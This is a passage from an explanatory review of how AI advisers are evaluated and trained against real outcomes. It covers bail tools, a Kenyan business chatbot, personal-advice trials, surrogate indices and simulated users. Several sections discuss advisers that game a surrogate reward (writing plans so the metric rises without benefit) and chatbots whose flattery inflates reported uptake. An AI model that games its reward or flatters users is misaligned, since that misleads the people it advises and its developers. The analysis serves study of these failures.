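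One likely reason is that the program predicts poorly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six such tools, including this one. Given one person who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tools had a 64% to 73% chance of scoring the first person higher, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

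The other likely reason is that cash bail changes few people's behavior. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the recommendation changes 5.6% of decisions, and those people are spread evenly across cases, it can prevent misconduct by about 3 people in every 1,000. Even if courts always followed such advice, most outcomes would stay the same.

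The measure of error also has a weakness, because it counts cash bail as correct for someone who will commit a crime whatever the judge decides, even though the bail doesn't prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the person would do under each option, but estimating that takes stronger assumptions. An adviser rewarded for reducing these errors would become good at predicting crime, but the county wanted one that could prevent it.

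### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

A shop owner's decisions presumably affect her profits more than a bail decision affects crime. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice improves those decisions. In a five-month trial, they gave a random subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant based on GPT-4 and tracked revenues and profits.

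The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse. Both figures are less certain than a result for all 640 entrepreneurs would be, because each is based on only part of the sample.

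Otis and colleagues conclude that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Suppose the assistant offers an owner five ideas, one of which would raise her profits by 20% while the other four would each lower them by 10%. An owner who can spot the good idea gains 20%, while one who picks at random loses 4% on average and would have done better without the assistant. Both receive the same advice, so a grader who read only the answer could not tell which owner it would help.

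The weaker owners may have suffered mainly from what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which comes from following advice in the wrong cases. This explanation is less certain than the trial's main result because the researchers randomized access to the assistant, not the owners' choices among its suggestions. Weaker owners may also have had less money or time to carry out a good idea. A follow-up trial could test the explanation by randomly giving some owners a list of ideas and others only the one that best suits their business.

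The split also makes the choice of reward matter a great deal. At the rates in the trial, a strong business that earns $500 a month would gain $75, and a weak one that earns $100 would lose $8. A developer who added up the profits would see a clear success, although one of the two owners was worse off. Training the assistant on total profits would then teach it mostly what works for strong businesses.

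An experiment in Alibaba's customer service produced nearly the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), access to a generative AI tool raised the rated quality of service among weaker agents but lowered it among the best fifth. The measure of whether agents had solved a customer's problem was whether the customer came back within three days. Customers of the top agents did so slightly more often, by 0.9 percentage points, while the tool made no clear difference for the weaker agents.

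The results may differ from those in Kenya because the choices were of different kinds. A customer-service agent needs a good reply to one customer, which the tool can supply. A business owner has to decide which of several plausible plans fits her shop, and that may be what weak owners do worst. This is only a guess, since there are just two trials and their settings are so different.

### What human consultants achieved

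Trials of human consultants suggest that business advice can have large effects when the adviser stays to help carry it out. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, David McKenzie and colleagues gave months of free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The study covered only 17 firms, very few by the standards of the sample-size calculations above, but the effect was large and the researchers measured each plant repeatedly. About nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants.

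In Mexico, Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar ran a trial with 432 small and medium-sized businesses, some of which received a year of consulting. Productivity and return on assets improved in the advised businesses. Five years after the programme, they still had about 50% more employees than the others, according to social security records.

These gains are larger than the average effect in Kenya, but the consultants had several advantages. They spent months with each firm, whereas the Kenyan assistant only answered questions, and the Indian plants were big enough for better stock control to save a lot of money. The consultants also helped managers put the advice into practice, which Otis and colleagues think the weaker Kenyan owners did badly. If they are right, an AI adviser might help owners more by checking on them every week than by having better ideas.

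### Personal advice from a chatbot

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested advice about people's private lives. The trial, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

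By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60% reported following it even when a language model had rated the stakes as high. But on standard well-being questionnaires, the people who had discussed a problem scored no better than those who had talked about hobbies. They had scored slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby.

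If Luettgau and colleagues had compared advice with no conversation at all, they might have credited the advice with an effect of the chat itself. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that people felt happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal about the same subjects, especially sad ones. But because both groups in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had a conversation, it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

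The advice was also safe by professional standards. Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics and graded sample answers, which the researchers used to train a model that screened every message. A manual check of the flagged messages found that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and the screening blocked these before anyone saw them. Advice can evidently pass a safety rubric almost every time without making people feel any better.

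### When people say they followed advice

The trial's most awkward result is that 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though it had not been instructed to give any. This is partly because the chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so someone who said she had followed its advice about watercolours, for example, may have been telling the truth. Other participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

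A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let t be the share of people who really followed the advice, and f the share of the rest who say that they did. Then

reported share = t + (1 − t)f.

If everyone is honest, f is zero and t is 75.6%. At the other extreme, suppose that all the reports in the hobby group were false and that people who discussed a problem were equally prone to false reports. Then f is 0.595, and

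t = (0.756 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) ≈ 40%.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two, but the data don't show where.

The quantity t also doesn't measure uptake, because someone who was already planning to see her doctor can honestly say that she followed advice to see her doctor. Subtracting the control group's 59.5% doesn't solve this. The remaining 16 points are the difference between how often people acted on advice about their health or careers and how often other people acted on advice about hobbies. They don't show how many of the first group would have done the same things anyway.

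Researchers could answer that question with the kidney team's design, which delivered recommendations for only half of the patients. After each conversation about a problem, a model could write down three specific suggestions and show them to a random half of the participants. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone the same questions about whether they had done those three things. Some answers would still be false, but false answers would be about equally common in both groups if nobody knew which actions had been suggested. Records such as step counts or job applications would be more reliable than participants' answers.

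People's reports of following advice are also a misleading reward. Participants who said they had followed the chatbot's advice about a problem improved more in well-being than those who said they hadn't, but the same gap, if anything larger, appeared among people who had talked about hobbies. Without that control group, a developer might take the gap as proof that the advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people motivated to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. In an exploratory analysis, people also reported following the advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them.

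The trial also found a benefit from personalisation, and this result avoids that difficulty because the researchers assigned personalisation at random. Half of the participants who discussed a problem used a version of the chatbot that had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. Of these participants, 77.7% reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher. They were still no better off than the hobby group. But a trainer usually has to choose between two versions of an adviser, and the comparison is usable evidence for that choice.

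### Where each kind of advice fell short

| Setting | Uptake | Average outcome | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail court | 5.6 points more agreement | No change in errors or new crime | No group clearly |
| Kenyan businesses | Depended on the owner's choice of suggestions | No clear effect | Stronger businesses; weaker ones lost |
| Personal problems | 75.6% said they followed advice, against 59.5% in the control group | No gain in well-being over talking about hobbies | People with the personalised version, compared with the other version |

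All three averages are close to zero, but the remedies differ. More persuasive advice would hardly help the bail court, because the judge's decision has little effect on crime. It could do harm in Kenya, where weaker owners may already be acting on the wrong suggestions. A developer who saw only the average outcomes could not tell these cases apart. Recording what people planned, which suggestions they chose and what they then did would cost little compared with running the trial.

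The UK result is harder to interpret because well-being is a broad measure. Good advice about a job application could work and still barely affect how someone feels about life in general. The advice could also take longer to work than the researchers waited. The Mexican businesses were still employing more people after five years, whereas someone who changed careers on the chatbot's advice might still have been in her old job at the time of the second survey.

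## Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

If advice takes years to show results, training can't wait for them. Reinforcement learning improves a model in steps, and each step needs rewards for answers from the latest version. If those rewards took two years to arrive, ten steps would take twenty years.

Late successes may also be too rare to learn from. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), which tests language models on running businesses, notes that a small group of attempts may contain no successes for training to compare with the failures. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a group of eight contains no successes about 85% of the time.

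Online platforms have a similar problem because they want to know whether a change will keep people coming back for months, but they usually test it for days or weeks. They therefore rely on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from 15 such platforms. In its standard example, a platform tests a change to its ranking algorithm and wants to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people will use the platform daily in six months.

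### When an early measure can replace a late one

Correlation with the late outcome doesn't make an early measure a valid surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. For anyone who already knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received must add nothing to the prediction of the late outcome. In symbols,

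P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S),

where Y is the late outcome, S the surrogate and W the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. If both conditions hold, a treatment can affect Y only by changing S.

This is hard to satisfy. Prentice considers using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with it are equally likely to die whether or not they were screened.

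The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed what can happen when the criterion fails. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress those beats might be expected to save lives. The researchers found a drug that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

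| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Cardiac arrest or death from arrhythmia | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. If they had measured only the extra beats, they would have recorded a success. The extra beats did predict death, but the drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that the count didn't show.

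### The surrogate index

A single early measure seldom captures everything a treatment does. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that tests don't measure. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They need a new trial that records the early measures, and older data that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. The older data don't have to show who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

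1. In the older data, fit the late outcome to the early measures and people's background characteristics. The fitted value is the surrogate index, E[Y | S, X], where X stands for those characteristics.
2. Calculate the index for each person in the new trial.
3. Subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

Suppose older records show how shops fared two years after their owners asked for business advice:

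| Three months after asking | In profit after two years |
|---|---|
| No costed plan, sales flat | 30% |
| Costed plan, sales flat | 40% |
| No costed plan, sales rising | 50% |
| Costed plan, sales rising | 60% |

A costed plan goes with 10 more points of success, and rising sales with 20. In a new trial, an AI adviser raises the share of owners with a costed plan from 20% to 60%, and the share with rising sales from 40% to 45%. The predicted effect on success after two years is

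0.40 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 points,

and the developer has this estimate after three months.

The estimate is right only if the early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion. Athey and colleagues add a condition they call comparability, which means that people with the same background and early measures have the same prospects in the older data as in the new trial. Comparability would fail if the older shops had opened during a boom.

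### Nine years of results from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To predict this result without using it, they fitted the index to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then applied it to the early employment, earnings and welfare payments of the people in Riverside.

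| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Predicted nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would last would have led to an overestimate of more than 80%, because the programme's benefits faded. The index also predicted a gain of $239 in quarterly earnings, and the true gain was $249.

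Part of this prediction was easy because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that Athey and colleagues had already observed. Those quarters account for 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. The index predicted about 4.1 of the remaining 4.4 points, which is still impressive.

With six quarters of data, the early measures seemed to capture nearly all of the programme's effect, as Prentice's criterion requires. But the comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside had different prospects from people elsewhere with the same early measures. Without that assumption, the data would have been consistent with any effect between −7.6 and 19.4 points. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the direct estimate, but it doesn't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

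### How the prediction goes wrong

An adviser can affect the outcome in a way that the early measures miss, as the heart drugs did. Suppose the AI adviser in the shop example also persuades owners to take out expensive loans. Their plans and sales look good at three months, but the repayments cut the owners' chance of being in profit at two years by 8 points. The index still predicts a gain of 5 points, but the real effect is a loss of 3.

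An adviser can also change the surrogate without changing the outcome. In the older records, owners with costed plans may have succeeded because careful people tend to write plans. If the AI adviser writes the plan, a careless owner gets one too and may be no better off. In that case, the real gain would be 1 point, without the 4 points that the index credits to plans. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on an informative advertisement predict purchases because people who click are often interested in the product, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who will never buy.

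*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how hidden causes of this kind can make a change look good because short-term engagement rises, even though fewer people stay in the long run. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends Athey and colleagues' method to allow for hidden causes.

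### Which early measures suit advice

Uptake is an obvious early measure to consider, because advice that doesn't change what people do is unlikely to affect the outcome. But people also follow poor advice, as in the kitchen game, and the extra uptake in the kidney trial brought patients no clear benefit.

Prentice points out that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Smoking histories could stand in for lung cancer when comparing anti-smoking courses, but not when comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease. Uptake of advice has the same limit. It could be a fair surrogate for comparing two ways of telling the mother of a feverish baby to go to hospital, but it would be useless for comparing "go to hospital" with "wait until morning".

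There is little evidence that gains in users' knowledge can stand in for later outcomes. In the Oxford chatbot trial, the control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions but no better at choosing the right action. An adviser rewarded for its users' quiz scores might also teach to the quiz, as schools sometimes teach to the test. Knowledge is still valuable in itself if the aim is informed consent, as in *Montgomery*.

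The quality of a person's plan is closer to the decision, but people may not carry out a good plan well. In the Kenyan clinics, better treatment plans on paper didn't clearly reduce treatment failures. A developer could therefore check, a few weeks later, whether the owner has taken the first steps in her plan.

Satisfaction has been the least reliable early measure. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, two chatbots received nearly equal first ratings, although one left its customers much worse off. Mood is no better a guide, since it dipped slightly after the UK conversations but had recovered weeks later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logged conversations to estimate how a health coach would perform if it always used its software tools instead of never using them. In two of four groups of users, always using the tools was estimated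 to raise the coach's score on an objective measure but lower satisfaction. That measure was not a later health outcome, so the study can't show whether it or satisfaction better predicts later health.

An early measurement of the outcome itself may be better than any of these. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms often find this simple surrogate hard to improve on, and the job-training index also relied on early employment and earnings. For a shop owner, it would be her profit after three months. But experts at the workshop warned that it can fail after a radical change. Opening a second branch is an example. The owner pays for rent and equipment before the customers arrive, so rewarding an adviser for profit at three months would teach it not to recommend expansion.

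### Training on a surrogate

Recommender systems already learn from surrogates. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) treats people's return visits to items they had saved as an early sign that they will keep using a platform, and reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) rewards recommendations based on how much browsing a model predicts will follow from them. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy optimized for 1–6 months of revenue did not detectably improve on existing practice, but after one month the study's surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from the real 18-month results.

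Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, come closer to training a language model this way. Their model edits written instructions for tuning the advertisements on a video platform. A randomized test compares each edit with the current version, and a second model predicts the seven-day result from the first day's data. The researchers found that the link between early and late results differs across groups of users, so a single predictor mainly fits the largest group. This could also matter for business advice, since among owners like those in the Kenyan trial, the same early signs of activity might predict profit for strong businesses and loss for weak ones.

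Surrogates often look reliable before anyone optimizes them. Most experts at the workshop thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that the surrogate index would have approved only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported, and that 21% of the changes it approved lacked that support. Together these figures imply that only about one change in ten passed the two-month test, so rejecting every change would have matched the two-month decisions about 90% of the time.

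Training is a harder test than these because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. In the shop example, suppose adviser A questions owners until half of them have costed their own plans, and these plans add 10 points of success. Adviser B writes plans for owners until 95% have one, but its plans add nothing. Measured against the 20% who would have had a plan anyway, the surrogate credits A with 3 points and B with 7.5, so training would favour B. Once nearly every owner has a plan, having one no longer distinguishes careful owners from careless ones, and the correlation that justified the surrogate disappears.

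An expert at the workshop described the same danger as "metric gaming". A platform might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Facebook removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts listed changes to content quality among the few cases where such reversals are common. Advice is probably another, since flattery and false confidence also please people at first and disappoint them later.

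### What checks against late outcomes would cost

The only way to discover such failures is to follow some people until the late outcome occurs. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate without at least a few long experiments.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a cheap form of this check for language models. They use a small sample of expensive ratings to convert a grader's cheap scores into predictions. For each new model, they then collect a few more expensive ratings and test whether the average error is zero:

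E[Y − f(S, X)] = 0,

where f is the prediction. The check caught a deliberately unhelpful model, whose quality the predictions overstated by 0.31. The expensive ratings came from GPT-5, however, so the study doesn't show that the scores predict what happens to people.

With real outcomes, the check needs more patience than money. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of noticing that the index overstates owners' success by 3 points. The number of advised owners to follow for two years is about

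(2.8 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,200,

where 0.5 is the spread of a yes-or-no outcome and 2.8 corresponds to the 80% chance. If tracing each owner costs $50, the check costs about $110,000. But a recession could produce the same 3-point gap. To rule that out, the developer needs a comparison group without the advice, which raises the total to about 8,800 people and $440,000. The comparison group also has to go without advice that might have helped.

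Sigerson and colleagues say that learning the weights from experiments instead of old records takes at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures. An index built from uptake, knowledge, plan quality and satisfaction would need at least four, with about 35,000 people in all. Platforms also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so they have few long-run results for the most harmful changes. A developer that withdrew bad advice promptly, as it should, would have the same gap in its evidence.

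If the developer enrolled a new group of owners every three months, results would arrive every three months after the first two years. But each result would describe the adviser as it was two years earlier, and experts at the workshop warned that surrogates go out of date as the changes being tested evolve. Athey and colleagues suggest using intermediate outcomes as an earlier check. For example, the developer could test at six months whether the three-month measures had correctly predicted the owners' profits. That might expose the expensive loans once repayments began, but it would miss harm that took longer to appear.

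## Simulated users and simulated consequences

A developer who can't wait two years to see how a shop owner fares can try to simulate those years in a few minutes. The developer can also get the missing counterfactual by running the simulation twice from the same starting point with different advice. But the difference in outcomes applies to a real owner only if the simulation is accurate.

The developer has to simulate both how the owner responds to advice and what happens once she acts. A language model can play the owner, but predicting the results of her actions requires a model of whatever she is dealing with, such as a disease, a stock market or the local demand for groceries.

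### Training against a simulated user

Chatbots that earn a reward for each separate reply seldom ask questions, because a question solves nothing by itself. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead reward a reply for where it leads:

1. The assistant writes several possible replies to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and continues the conversation from each reply for up to two more exchanges. It does this three times per reply, because a user could react in different ways.
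3. A program scores each continued conversation.
4. The average score becomes the reply's reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The score is

match with a reference answer − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity,

where λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, without asking the user. The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply rated the finished program higher. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since the first program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. When the reward also covered the next two exchanges, the question scored much higher because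 it led to a correct program.

The benefits of the training carried over to real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write a document with one of three assistants. They report a 17.6% gain in satisfaction, and people using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original. The trained model also asked questions somewhat too often. In a separate test, it asked for clarification of 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

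This method is harder to apply to advice because it requires a right answer. In the writing task, the simulated user receives a "goal document" that shows exactly what would satisfy her, and the score compares the assistant's final text with that document. A shop owner wondering about a second branch has no finished plan to compare the advice with. The simulated user also can't discover that she wanted the wrong thing, and she never acts on the advice, because the simulation ends with the conversation.

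The prompt tells the model playing her to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes, such as writing 2099 for 2009, so the assistant practises on the kinds of confusion the researchers thought of.

### Changing only the simulated user

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges, grading rubric and training method, and varied only the model that played the user. Three of the simulated users were ordinary language models instructed to act like a person. The fourth was a model they had trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

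They then paired each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with, and gave it 1,024 real conversations to continue. Each conversation had a checklist of what a good reply should do.

| Assistant trained against | Judges' score with the basic role-playing user | Judges' score with the fitted user | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% |
| Basic role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% |
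| Role-playing user, real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% |
| Role-playing user with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% |
| Fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% |

All four trained versions of the assistant looked about equally good when tested with the basic role-playing user, but they differed when tested with the fitted user and on the checklists. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant, but fitting a larger model to real messages did.

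In the test with people, 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one to continue the conversation from. The assistant trained against the basic role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. The one trained against the fitted user won 58.1% against the untrained version and 57.3% against the role-playing version.

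The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that same user and 12 with a simulated user it hadn't trained with, but showed no measurable gain with people. Suh and colleagues suggest testing with several simulated users as a practical substitute for a user study. Here, that test ranked the assistants correctly but overstated the weakest one's improvement. The language models that did the scoring may have contributed to the overstatement, along with the simulated users.

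The result seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, since Wu and colleagues also trained against a role-playing model and people liked the assistant it produced. The difference may come from their larger assistant, the reference answer included in their reward, or the way people judged. Their participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant, whereas participants in the other study compared responses side by side, before seeing what a clarifying question would lead to. Neither study was designed to tell these explanations apart.

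Suh and colleagues measured which replies participants preferred, but did not check whether the blog posts found readers or the personal statements won anyone a place. One participant preferred a reply because it was slightly longer. The advantage from the fitted user was largest for creative writing, role play and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or programming. This suggests that the assistant had become better at suiting its users, with little change in its ability to solve their problems.

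Making simulated users more realistic also doesn't prevent the flattery that comes from rewarding users' approval. An assistant may even learn to flatter more effectively from an accurate simulation than from a crude one.

### What simulated users leave out

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* directly measures how closely simulated users resemble real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, a role normally given to a language model. They compared 31 simulators with these people and combined the results in an index from 0 to 100.

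The index averages six scores. Four of them compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at a time, requests for clarification, and reactions to the assistant's mistakes. Each behaviour gets a score of

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's figure and H the human one. If 20% of real customers' messages were polite and 60% of the simulator's were, the score would be 50. The other two parts of the index measure whether the assistant succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with people, and whether simulated customers rate the service as people do.

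The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start, seldom complained when the assistant made a mistake, and rated the service too generously. The human score is only an approximate benchmark for real customers, because the participants were acting out a task rather than solving a problem of their own.

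A model called UserLM-8B, fitted to real users' messages in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' best simulator, scored only 62.0, possibly because people who chat with a general assistant behave differently from customers with a booking to change. A model fitted to one kind of conversation may simulate another poorly, which is a problem for advice, since few developers have records of people asking about second branches. The studies also measured different things. A simulated user can still be useful for training even if it doesn't closely resemble real users.

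Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found similar faults in conversations closer to advice. They took about 1,000 real conversations from 16 fields, including health, law and personal finance, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the ordinary language models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users leave out much of the friction that real people bring, so tests that use them may make a chatbot look better than it is.

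For an adviser, the extra disclosure could be the most damaging of these faults. Participants in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots often left out symptoms, and an adviser learns to ask about missing facts only if its training partner leaves them out as well. Suppose that asking a saver about her debts costs 2 points in lost patience, and that it improves the advice by 10 points if she has a large debt she hasn't mentioned. If 90% of simulated savers with such debts mention them unprompted, asking changes the average score by

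0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1,

and training will discourage the question. If only 30% of real savers mention theirs, the same question is worth

0.7 × 10 − 2 = +5.

### A lifetime of financial advice

Financial advice is well suited to simulation because the effects of saving and investing follow largely from arithmetic, and there are long records of wages and share prices. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's financial advice throughout their adult lives.

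They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing, and kept the requests of 952. They also built a life-cycle model, a standard tool in economics that follows people year by year through jobs, unemployment, pay rises, market swings and retirement. Each of 1,000 simulated people starts at 22 with no savings. Every year until 89, the simulation repeats these steps:

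1. It picks a request from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the request in at most 200 words.
3. A smaller model turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, safe savings, share funds, individual shares and other risky assets.
4. The life-cycle model draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns, which determine the person's finances for the next request.

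One example shows how the third step can affect the result. A simulated 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year. The simulation picks for her a request from a man who wants to go out more without harming his savings. GPT-5.2 suggests investing 15–25% of gross pay and moving $300–600 a month into an account for fun. The smaller model records $12,445 for share funds, which is 20% of her take-home pay, and $5,400 for safe savings. The $5,400 is exactly twelve times $450, the midpoint of the suggested fun money. The smaller model thus seems to have counted the fun money as savings, which would raise her saving rate from 20% to 29%. One case can't show how common such errors are, but they would build up over a simulated lifetime.

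Overall, the advice looked sensible. Nearly everyone who followed it had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas over 20% of the survey's respondents in every age group had less than that. Those who followed it also held mostly diversified stock funds and reduced the proportion they held in stocks after about age 45. Choukhmane and colleagues obtained similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

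The advice did worse when circumstances changed. In the paper's March 2026 version, Choukhmane and colleagues report that people who lost their jobs cut their spending by around 50%, about as much as their income fell, although they had savings for this purpose. In the model's optimal plan, they draw on those savings and their spending hardly falls. The chatbot also seldom advised rebalancing, which means selling some of whatever has grown to restore the intended mix. If a rising market took someone's equities from 60% to 65% of their wealth, the share typically stayed at 65%. Past research found that real investors undo about half of such drift.

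Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a detailed request like one a finance professor might write. With this request, spending fell less after a job loss, but rebalancing did not increase. They think the chatbot mostly tells people where to put new savings and says little about moving existing savings.

### Whose questions lead to more wealth

The wording of the requests affected the results too. Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation with requests from one group at a time, keeping the pay, job losses and market returns the same. The March version gives these differences:

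| Requests written by | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $59,890 (4.1%) lower | 3.5 points less in risky assets |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | $45,878 (4.1%) lower | 2.4 points less in risky assets |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $99,797 (5.7%) lower | 4.3% less saving |

The July version gives the gaps as roughly 4–6%. The dollar figures are imprecise, with standard errors between $26,000 and $31,000.

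Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's advice differed because men and women wrote different requests or because of the writer's sex itself. They took the requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended risky assets came from what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the added sentence alone.

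A gap in average wealth doesn't prove that the poorer group got worse advice. Holding fewer shares lowers average wealth but also limits losses in a crash, and some people would choose that. Choukhmane and colleagues say the label's effect could reflect either reasonable guesses about women's circumstances or stereotypes in the training data. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article from MIT's business school, Vereckey reports Choukhmane's view that the field has no accepted benchmark for how such advice should vary between people.

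All these figures assume that people follow the advice fully every year. Suppose a woman who earns $60,000 would save 5% unaided, and the chatbot recommends 20%. Following the advice fully would add $9,000 a year to her savings. If she moved only 30% of the way towards it, as people typically do in laboratory experiments, it would add $2,700. Partial compliance could also do harm that the simulation can't show. She might buy the share funds but skip the emergency savings, then lose her job in a crash and have to sell the funds when prices are low.

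### When the answer was in the assumptions

A simulation of consequences is most trustworthy when its rules are well known and its numbers come from data. Compound interest, tax schedules, and death rates by age meet this standard. Wages and share prices are less certain, but the life-cycle model draws on decades of records.

Even in this model, some conclusions follow directly from the assumptions. Choukhmane and colleagues set the returns on individual shares and on assets such as cryptocurrency so that neither could improve a portfolio of bonds and a broad share fund. This is reasonable, but it means the simulation can't provide evidence that avoiding cryptocurrency is wise.

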